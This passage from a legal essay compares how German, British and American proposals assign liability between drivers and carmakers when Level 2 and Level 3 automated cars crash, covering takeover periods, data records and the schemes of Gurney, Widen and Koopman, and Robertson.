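The British rule fits the evidence on attention better. People who supervise a reliable car often fail to act on a hazard even when they are looking at it, so a law that relies on people to spot hazards while reading would prevent few crashes. The rule's weakness is that it doesn't cover someone who notices a danger and does nothing. A criminal penalty for ignoring a danger the person actually saw would fix this without requiring anyone to keep watch, though prosecutors would struggle to prove what the person saw.

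Britain makes an exception for dangers that exist at the start of a journey. Under section 54, a user-in-charge commits an offence by using an automated car if its state would obviously make it dangerous when they switch the feature on. They could be guilty if they set off with a badly damaged tyre, but not if a sound tyre burst an hour later.

### Requests issued just before impact

If the law moved responsibility to the driver as soon as the system issued a takeover request, a carmaker could avoid blame by having the system issue the request and switch off one second before a likely collision. In *Benavides*, Autopilot switched off 1.65 seconds before impact, although nobody established that Tesla had designed it to do so for that reason.

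Both laws prevent this, but in different ways. In Germany, the driver cannot have delayed culpably in one second, and a system that gives so little notice may not meet the requirement to leave enough time in reserve. The objection vzbv raised in 2016 still applies, because the Act does not define how much time is enough. In Britain, the person is immune until the transition period ends. If they grab the wheel in the last second and still hit the van, they remain immune as long as they drove as well as could reasonably be expected in that second.

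Cases are harder near the end of the British handover period, because tired drivers may take control before they understand the traffic, as in UDV's experiment. The Act refers to time to "prepare" as well as to "assume" control, which supports a period longer than 10 seconds. But in a particular case, a court would apply whatever period the government had authorised, however tired the driver was.

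### Who has to prove what

Germany requires every car with an automated driving function to store the time and its satellite position at each change of control between driver and system, each takeover request and each technical fault. Police and other traffic authorities may obtain the data. After a crash, the keeper must arrange for the data to reach anyone who needs it for a legal claim. The law firm Noerr said an early draft left it "totally unclear" who had to hand over the records.

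Such records can show whether the car was driving and when it asked for help, but not where the driver was looking, whether they heard the alert or when the van came into view. Whether the driver's delay was culpable depends on those facts. The missing evidence counts against the driver in a civil claim, where they are liable unless they can show that they were not at fault, but in their favour in a criminal case, where the prosecution has to prove fault.

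In Britain, a defendant who wants the immunity must prove that they were a user-in-charge at the time and that the transition period had not ended, which is an unusual burden in a criminal case. Under general English law, they would only have to show that this was more likely than not. If they argue instead that the car failed to deal safely with their lack of response, they need only produce enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

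A defendant cannot meet the first burden without the car's records, which the manufacturer may hold. The Act lets the government require companies to collect information and share it with public authorities and with businesses such as insurers. The Act's list of recipients does not specifically mention defendants, though it is not exhaustive. The regulations should give defendants the same access as insurers, because the immunity is of little use to a defendant who cannot prove when the request came.

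A fixed period also makes small timing errors important. Suppose the car's recorder puts the request at 14:03:10 and a dashboard camera in another vehicle puts the crash at 14:03:20. If either clock is wrong by a second, the crash may have happened before or after a 10-second limit expired. A German court would give more weight to what the driver was doing after the request than to the one-second difference.

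California's vehicle code requires a fuller record. Makers must certify that an autonomous car keeps its sensor data from at least the last 30 seconds before a collision. In the example, this data would help show whether the van was detectable, which is relevant to a claim against the maker. But it might reveal nothing about the driver unless it included footage from the camera facing them.

German law can also require handover data to be deleted before a victim's time to sue runs out. It requires deletion after six months, or after three years if the car was in a crash. A victim normally has three years to sue, counted from the end of the calendar year in which they learned of the harm and who was responsible. After a crash in March, the data could therefore be gone about nine months before the deadline for a claim.

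## Proposals for classifying drivers and driving modes

German, British and French law sets the point in a handover at which a Level 3 user becomes responsible again, but leaves Level 2 drivers under the ordinary rules of traffic and liability. American scholars have proposed more general ways to divide fault between driver and maker. Jeffrey Gurney would classify the people in the driver's seat by their ability to prevent a crash. In *The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles* (2023), Widen and Koopman propose classifying the car's operating modes and adding rules for when responsibility passes between computer and person. For some crashes, one scheme would put most of the cost on the driver and the other would put all of it on the carmaker.

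### Gurney's four drivers

Gurney set out the scheme in a 2013 article, *Sue My Car Not Me*. In the abstract, which the blog post *Legal status of autonomous vehicles* (2014) reproduces, Gurney argues that the manufacturer should normally be liable for a crash in autonomous mode because the car probably caused it. Liability should shift back to the person in the driver's seat depending on what kind of driver they are and whether they could have prevented the crash.

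William Mattar, P.C.'s *Product Liability and the Self-Driving Car* (2017), an article by an American law firm, quotes Gurney's definitions of the four kinds.

| Driver | Who this is | Who should be liable |
|---|---|---|
| Disabled | Someone who cannot drive an ordinary car because of a physical disability, such as blindness or a missing limb | Maker |
| Diminished Capabilities | Someone elderly, drunk or under age, who would normally rely on others to drive | Maker in part |
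| Distracted | Someone who has chosen to do something else, such as reading, eating or using a phone | Maker in part |
| Attentive | Someone who watches the road as if they were driving | Driver, for most crashes |

The results follow from how much each person could have done. A blind person can grab the wheel but cannot steer safely. A drunk person or a child might manage to brake, but late or badly. Someone reading could avoid a crash only if the car sounded an alarm in time. The Attentive Driver has the best chance because they can see the danger coming.

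Gurney was concerned about lawsuits by injured occupants against the car's maker. Under comparative fault, the maker could argue that an occupant who was reading was more careless than one who was watching the road, and should therefore receive less compensation. As William Mattar, P.C. explains, Gurney thought this would undermine a major purpose of self-driving cars, which is to let people use their travel time productively. Courts should therefore consider whether the occupant could have prevented the crash, not what they were doing before it.

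This is persuasive at Level 3. If a carmaker sells a car in which people may read, and the car hits a wall without warning, it would be unfair to cut the owner's compensation because they were reading. At Level 2, though, looking away is itself a breach of the driver's duty. Applied literally, the scheme would make a Level 2 driver who was texting pay for only part of the damage, while one who was supervising properly would pay for most of it. A blind person who switched on a Level 2 system would owe nothing. Gurney wrote about cars in autonomous mode, so it is fairer to read the scheme as not covering Level 2.

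Even Level 3 does not fully suit Gurney's Disabled Driver, because SAE International requires a Level 3 user to be qualified and able to drive, which rules out blind people and children. The Disabled Driver belongs in a car that never needs a person to take over.

The categories are also rough. One of them groups a healthy 80-year-old with a drunk 30-year-old and a child, although they differ in both their abilities and whether they deserve blame. A driver with a missing limb may control an adapted car as well as anyone else. A driver who has fallen asleep doesn't fit any category well, because their capabilities are diminished but they have not chosen another task. If the ability to prevent the crash is what counts, a court could assess it directly, and the four labels would add little.

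A court would also have to decide when to assess that ability. A very drunk person may be unable to do anything in the last five seconds before a crash, but two hours earlier they could have stopped drinking or called a taxi. If only the last five seconds counted, people who incapacitated themselves more would owe less. The scheme therefore works only if courts also count earlier choices, as criminal courts do with drivers who fall asleep.

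### Whether the scheme rewards looking away

Gurney wanted to avoid penalising people for reading in a car that drives itself, but the scheme may leave people who watch the road owing more than those who read. Suppose two people use the same Level 3 car, and it makes ten dangerous errors with each of them. The first person watches the road, corrects eight of the errors and crashes twice. The second reads, corrects one and crashes nine times. Each crash causes $100,000 of damage. If the watcher is liable for all the damage in their crashes and the reader for a fifth of the damage in theirs, the watcher owes $200,000 and the reader owes $180,000. These figures are invented, but with them the reader would owe less whenever their share is below about 22 percent.

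The best reply is that Gurney's principle applies to each crash separately. If nobody could have prevented the watcher's two crashes, the watcher owes nothing for them. Watching would then add liability only for crashes the person could see coming and had time to avoid, and someone who lets such a crash happen deserves little sympathy. People also have a strong reason to watch the road whatever the law is, because a crash could injure them.

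The reply saves the principle but makes it harder to accept Gurney's conclusion that attentive drivers should be liable for most crashes. That conclusion is right only if attentive drivers who crash could usually have prevented it. Many of the drivers who crashed in Victor and colleagues' track test were looking at the obstacle and could have turned the wheel, but they expected the car to deal with it. Whether they were "able" to prevent the crash depends on whether ability means only being physically able to see and steer, or also having a correct idea of what the car will do. If it includes a correct idea of what the car will do, attentive drivers would be liable for far fewer crashes than Gurney thought.

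### The computer driver

Widen, a law professor, and Koopman, an engineer, developed their scheme in three papers. In *Winning the Imitation Game* (2023), they propose that legislatures create a legal category called the "computer driver". A person injured by a computer driver could bring a negligence claim against the manufacturer if the same driving would be negligent in a human.

*Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman* (2023), submitted to a congressional subcommittee, defines a computer driver as a computer that has sustained control of a vehicle's steering, and probably of other things such as speed. The definition covers Levels 2 to 5. Adaptive cruise control on its own would not count, because the person still steers.

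*Liability Rules for Automated Vehicle* (Widen and Koopman, 2024) proposes that courts compare the computer with an attentive and unimpaired human in similar circumstances. This standard is stricter than a comparison with the average driver. Koopman puts the American average at about one death per 100 million miles, but that figure includes crashes by drunk and distracted drivers. A carmaker could therefore show that its system was safer than average and still be liable for a particular crash that a sober, attentive person would have avoided.

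*Litigating Partial Autonomy* (Robertson, 2024) describes a crash on San Francisco's Bay Bridge that shows what difference the new category would make. On Thanksgiving Day in 2022, a Tesla suddenly changed lanes and stopped abruptly. Eight cars piled up and nine people were hurt, including a two-year-old. Tesla's Full Self-Driving feature was reportedly on, and the driver blamed it for braking without cause. A human who stopped like that for no reason would clearly be negligent. If the law recognized a computer driver, the victims could make the same argument about the software. In a product liability claim, they would have to prove that the car was defective, probably by paying experts to examine it. Owners' 354 complaints of unexpected braking in nine months would help, but the victims would still have to link that pattern to this crash.

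The proposal also has a constitutional reason. In the United States, the federal government regulates vehicle equipment, while the states regulate drivers and licensing. When equipment replaces the driver, it is no longer clear which government has authority. Widen and Koopman want to leave decisions about liability to the states, which treating the computer as a kind of driver would do. Existing rules on comparative fault would continue to apply, so a manufacturer could still argue that the cars behind were following too closely.

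One objection is that a computer can't be negligent. *Mind the Gaps* (2025), a paper on programming traffic rules into autonomous vehicles, describes carelessness and inattention as mental stances that only human minds can have. But it also says it is appropriate to compare an automated car's behaviour with what people would expect of a human driver, and it quotes an English judgment of 1856 that defines negligence by what a "prudent and reasonable man" would or would not do. This test is mostly about conduct. A human who concentrates hard and still drives badly is negligent, so a court can apply the test to a computer without deciding whether it was thinking, or what.

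The standard is harder to turn into engineering requirements. *Smart Automotive Technology Adherence to the Law* (McLachlan, Neil and colleagues, 2021) contrasts the precise technical rules for carmakers with the vague ones for drivers. An engineer can test whether brakes meet a regulation, but a duty to drive with due care depends on context that people understand and software may not. Some driving rules also make little sense for a machine. The British Highway Code tells drivers to use their mirrors throughout a journey, but a car may have rear-facing sensors. A court would have to consider the purpose of the rule, which is to know what is behind the car.

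Human driving might also be too low a standard for the machine. If a car's radar can detect a lorry in fog that no person could see, a computer that fails to use the radar has still driven as well as a careful human. The victim would then need to bring a product liability claim, which Widen and Koopman's scheme still allows.

### Four operating modes

The second part of the scheme divides driving into four modes. *Simplified Proposal for Vehicle Automation Modes* (Koopman, 2022) describes an earlier version in detail, and the table combines those descriptions with the later names.

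| Mode | The person's job | Who is responsible for safe driving |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | To drive, perhaps with help from cruise control or emergency braking | The person |
| Supervisory | To watch the road and step in when necessary | The maker or the person, depending on the transfer rules |
| Autonomous | None | The maker |
| Testing | To catch dangerous behaviour by immature software, after special training | The organisation running the test |

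Testing has its own mode because a company could otherwise put a person behind the wheel of an unfinished self-driving car and call it Level 2. Under this rule, Uber would have been responsible for how its test car drove in Tempe, even though Rafaela Vasquez was supposed to be watching. In 2022, Koopman also proposed that any car an ordinary licensed driver could not safely supervise should be put in the testing mode or treated as defective. Koopman thought this probably included cars that turn at junctions by themselves, and conceded that this view was controversial. It would be more controversial now that Mercedes is introducing a Level 2 system meant to assist from starting point to destination.

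The modes depend on what the person can realistically do, not on the manufacturer's label. In a separate criticism of a Pennsylvania bill, Koopman warned that a robotaxi company could call its vehicles Level 3 and have passengers agree, in terms they never read, to press a panic button if the car malfunctioned. A passenger in the back seat, perhaps a child, might then be to blame for a crash. Koopman said this might be an aggressive reading of the bill, but J3016 does let the manufacturer assign the level.

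Level 3 cars did not fit well into the 2022 version because Koopman wanted a rule that nobody could ever be forced to take control. An autonomous car that could not continue would have to stop somewhere reasonable by itself, so a Level 3 car that relies on its user to respond would break the rule. The later scheme accepts takeover requests, and Koopman's talk *Defining a Computer Driver for Automated Vehicle Accountability* applies it to both Level 2 and Level 3 features.

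The treatment of supervision also changed. In 2022, the supervising driver was responsible for safety unless the automation was defective, for example because it swerved into oncoming traffic or failed to handle something the maker had said it would. By 2023, the computer was responsible by default for as long as it was steering.

### When responsibility passes to the person

AutoVision News' *The Moral Crumple Zone* quotes Koopman's summary of the transfer rules: "when the computer driver is steering, the computer driver has the duty of care." The duty can return to the person if the car asks them to take over or if they ignore its warnings to pay attention, but in both cases they first get a 10-second "safe harbor." Widen and Koopman would bar courts, as a matter of law, from finding the person at fault during a set part of the takeover.

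*A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts* (Koopman, 2023) mentions two more rules for supervised driving. One requires effective driver monitoring, and the other obliges the person to intervene when it is reasonable to think they would know to do so. These rules are meant to stop carmakers from using the supervising driver as what Elish called a moral crumple zone. But the obligation to intervene can conflict with the safe harbour. If a person sees a stopped van two seconds after a takeover request and does nothing, the safe harbour would protect them even though they had breached the obligation. A statute would have to give one of the two rules priority.

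When the safe harbour ends, the person takes on a duty of care but is not automatically liable. They breach that duty only if a reasonable person would have done better, so someone whose car requests a takeover when a crash is already unavoidable has not been negligent. The tired drivers in UDV's experiment could make a similar argument, though a court might reply that they should not have let themselves get so tired.

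A ten-second safe harbour is reasonable for someone whom the car has allowed to read, but a shorter period would make more sense at Level 2, where the driver is supposed to be watching the road throughout. Ford's BlueCruise gave its first warning after the driver had looked away for five seconds. With a further ten seconds of safe harbour, a driver could look away for 15 seconds, or 500 metres at 120 km/h, before the duty of care passed to them.

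The two fatal BlueCruise crashes show how much depends on the monitoring. In San Antonio, the last warning came eight seconds before impact, so the safe harbour could not have run out even if the driver had ignored it. In Philadelphia, the driver had looked up after the last warning, and the car then recorded her as attentive while she was probably looking at a phone. On the warning rule alone, Ford would have been responsible for the driving in both crashes. The rule would give Ford a strong reason to improve the cameras and timers, since it would pay for whatever they missed, but it would also protect a drunk driver whose phone use the camera missed.

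The obligation to intervene could close this gap, depending on how courts read it. They could ask what the driver actually had reason to know, but someone absorbed in a phone may have known nothing about the stopped cars ahead. If they instead ask what a properly supervising driver would have known, the Philadelphia driver would probably be at fault. This second reading is fairer to the people she killed, but it would make the driver liable in most Level 2 crashes, because a watchful person could have seen most of the hazards. The rule about ignored warnings would then matter much less. At Level 2, the choice between these readings probably matters more than the length of the safe harbour.

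"Effective" monitoring also needs a definition, and Koopman proposed judging it by results. Under this test, a system's design is defective unless ordinary drivers without special training have at least as good a safety record with automated steering as they would without it in a comparable car. The test may be hard to apply, because researchers such as Cicchino have struggled to detect any difference in crash rates. A new system might be on sale for years before there was enough data to judge it.

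### Human and car as one system

Cassandra Burke Robertson, a law professor at Case Western Reserve University, proposes a change that courts could make without a new statute. Carmakers say a Level 2 driver must supervise constantly and is therefore fully responsible when supervision fails. Robertson argues that this is probably wrong under current American law, which allows shared liability, and also unfair. On one common economic view, liability should fall on whoever could have avoided the harm most cheaply, and a carmaker can often do that by changing the design.

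The driver and the maker depend on each other on the road, even though each has an interest in blaming the other in a lawsuit. Robertson therefore wants courts to judge the car and its human driver as a single system. A jury would consider how the system performs in practice, with drivers who get bored and trust the car too much, rather than with perfect supervision. Ford's statement that investigators found no equipment failures in BlueCruise would not rebut a claim judged this way.

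Reaction time is part of this test. Robertson counts it as a system fault if a car returns control faster than a person can mentally engage. Human limits should also determine where a feature works. Robertson cites a reviewer's criticism of a test video in which a car drove hands-off at 100 km/h on a winding, undivided road, close to oncoming lorries and in dazzling sunlight. The reviewer put the delay between a person's decision and their movement at about half a second, in which the car would cover 14 metres. The software might handle such a road nearly all the time, but if it steered towards a lorry by mistake, the driver would have almost no chance to correct it.

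Robertson wants cars to block the use of a feature outside its design domain whenever possible. Owner's manuals tend to list where a system is not safe to use, so drivers have to work out where it is safe.

The proposal fits what psychologists know about supervision, and it works at Level 2, where Gurney's scheme fails. Lawyers could also support it with experiments such as Victor and colleagues' track test. Robertson suggests that juries should hear about these human tendencies, because jurors may otherwise blame the driver too readily. Thinking about a single system might also reduce any prejudice against the manufacturer.

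But a jury that finds the whole system dangerous must still decide how to divide the loss. Two juries could agree on that finding, yet one could put 67 percent of the fault on the driver and the other 33 percent. Robertson expected makers to bear primary liability, perhaps with a reduction for the driver's fault, whereas the *Benavides* jury put most of the fault on the driver. One verdict is weak evidence, but it suggests that better framing alone will not make the percentages predictable.

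Robertson further suggests treating each software update as a product in its own right. If a court looks only at the car as it left the factory, the maker can say that the car met the standards of the time, even if the maker later learned of a weakness and could have fixed it remotely. Robertson also suggests that owners sue over exaggerated claims about automation before anyone gets hurt. Such lawsuits are worth less than injury suits, but they would make overselling expensive for makers sooner.

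### Whether existing law is enough

Some writers see no need for new categories. Brookings' *Products Liability and Driverless Cars* accepts that automation will raise complex questions but finds "no reason to expect that the legal system will be unable to resolve them". It argues that manufacturers already have strong incentives to build safe products and that liability questions need not delay the benefits to consumers. *Addressing Manufacturers’ Liability in Accidents Caused by Self-Driving Cars*, published in the student law review HULR, similarly argues that legislatures should let current law hold manufacturers responsible before introducing an alternative. It deals with fully autonomous cars, so its argument does not cover human supervision, the hardest part of Level 2 cases.

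The victims in *Benavides* won against Tesla under ordinary Florida law, which partly supports these writers. Robertson also thinks existing doctrine can produce fair results in many cases. Courts have adapted product liability to seat belts, airbags and cruise control, and a new statute could lock in rules that suit today's cars but not those of 2035.

MTLR's *Driving Uncertainty* is more pessimistic, calling product liability "unpromising" for people injured by partially self-driving cars because of how most American states handle such claims. Cost is a large part of the difficulty. The *Benavides* case took more than six years from crash to verdict and involved several expert witnesses. A claim worth tens of millions of dollars can justify that expense. But if a car on automated steering ran a red light and did $12,000 of damage to a taxi, no sensible lawyer would spend $200,000 on software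 experts to prove a defect. If the law treated the computer as the driver, the taxi's owner would only have to prove that the light was red.

Widen and Koopman's proposal is strongest here. Koopman expects everyday mishaps by computers to replace those by people, and would keep product liability for its more usual role. JURIST adds that the industry's confidence in existing law is mostly about civil claims, and is misplaced because questions about criminal liability at Level 3 remain unanswered. This second argument is weaker, because a gap in criminal law is a reason to amend criminal law but does not show that injured people lack a civil remedy.

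The case for a computer driver is also weaker in Germany and Britain, where the keeper or insurer of a car that is lawfully driving itself must already pay the victim. The category might still matter there when an insurer tries to recover the money from the maker.

Another option is strict liability, under which the maker would pay for crashes whether or not it was at fault. *The Cost of AI Driven Accidents*, a law-and-economics paper, considers this the likely rule for Level 5 but finds it unclear which rule would suit Levels 2 and 3, where people may rely too much on the system and become more careless. If the maker paid for every Level 2 crash, drivers would have less financial reason to watch the road. They would still risk injury and prosecution, but those risks don't seem to stop people from using their phones while driving now.

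### Five people in the driver's seat

Suppose a car with automated steering fails to detect a stopped van and hits it, injuring the person in the van. The table shows who would probably be liable to the injured person, depending on which of five people was in the car's driver's seat. The Level 2 car has been warning that person for more than ten seconds if it could tell they were not watching. The Level 3 car has given no warning or takeover request. Gurney did not design his scheme for Level 2, so that column shows the result if a court extended the scheme to Level 2 cars.

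| Person | Gurney, Level 2 | Widen and Koopman, Level 2 | Gurney, Level 3 | Widen and Koopman, Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texting | Shared | Driver | Shared | Maker |
| Asleep | Probably shared | Driver | Probably shared | Maker |
| Drunk, with eyes on the road | Shared | Driver, if a sober person would have known to step in | Shared | Maker, unless a sober person would have known to step in |
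| Blind | Maker | Unclear | Maker | Maker |
| Sober and watching | Mostly driver | Driver, if there was time to step in | Mostly driver | Maker, unless they should have known to step in |

Gurney's scheme gives the same result for texting at Level 2 and Level 3, because the person is equally able to prevent the crash. Widen and Koopman's mode-based scheme gives different results, because the Level 2 driver has ignored warnings and the Level 3 user has done nothing wrong. The mode-based scheme is clearly better here, because a rule that ignores whether the driver was allowed to text will be unfair to someone.

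A sleeping driver can't prevent a crash, so a narrow reading of Gurney's principle would excuse them. Robertson describes a case from December 2022 in which German police followed a Tesla for 15 minutes at about 110 km/h while its driver lay back with eyes apparently closed. If the car had hit someone, few people would have accepted the driver's inability to react as an excuse. Under Widen and Koopman's rules, the driver would have been responsible ten seconds after first ignoring a warning, if the car gave one. At Level 3, sleep makes no difference to the crash with the van, because a driver who was awake and reading would have hit it too.

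Gurney's scheme has a serious weakness in how it treats drunk drivers. At both levels, a drunk person would pay for part of the harm from a crash, while a sober person watching the road would pay for most of the harm from an identical one. Widen and Koopman's proposal avoids this if courts judge the drunk person by what a sober one would have done. Their rule about warnings would not help, because a gaze camera may not trigger a warning for a drunk driver whose eyes are on the road.

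Neither scheme deals well with a blind person using one of these cars. Gurney makes the manufacturer liable, which would be right for a car sold to carry people who cannot drive, but not for one whose maker requires a licensed supervisor. Under Widen and Koopman's rules, the result at Level 2 might depend on whether the camera detected that the person could not see. A blind person facing forwards could pass a simple check of head position and never get a warning. Ordinary negligence law works better because it treats a person who cannot see as careless for setting off in a car they have to supervise. The same reasoning applies at Level 3 on any trip where the person might have to take over.

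The schemes differ most on a sober Level 3 user who is watching the road despite having no duty to. Gurney would hold this user liable for most crashes. Widen and Koopman would hold the manufacturer responsible unless it was reasonable to expect the user to step in. Their result is easier to defend, because a user who chooses to watch has probably made the car safer. It still exposes that user to slightly more liability than one who is reading, because someone watching is more likely to know that something is wrong.

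A takeover request changes the Level 3 results. If it came four seconds before the crash, Widen and Koopman's safe harbour would cover all five people. Gurney's principle would require a closer look at each of them, because someone who needed three seconds to put down a phone would have had only one second left to brake. If it came 12 seconds before, all five would have a duty of care under Widen and Koopman's scheme, including the blind person, who could not carry it out. Gurney would excuse the blind person and hold the person who was texting liable for much more of the harm than before, because 12 seconds is usually long enough to stop.

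A court could combine the two approaches by using Widen and Koopman's rules to decide who owed a duty of care at each moment, then Gurney's question about ability to decide whether the person could have prevented the crash. The first step needs time-stamped records of warnings and takeover requests, and the second needs evidence about the particular driver and road, much as in an ordinary crash case.
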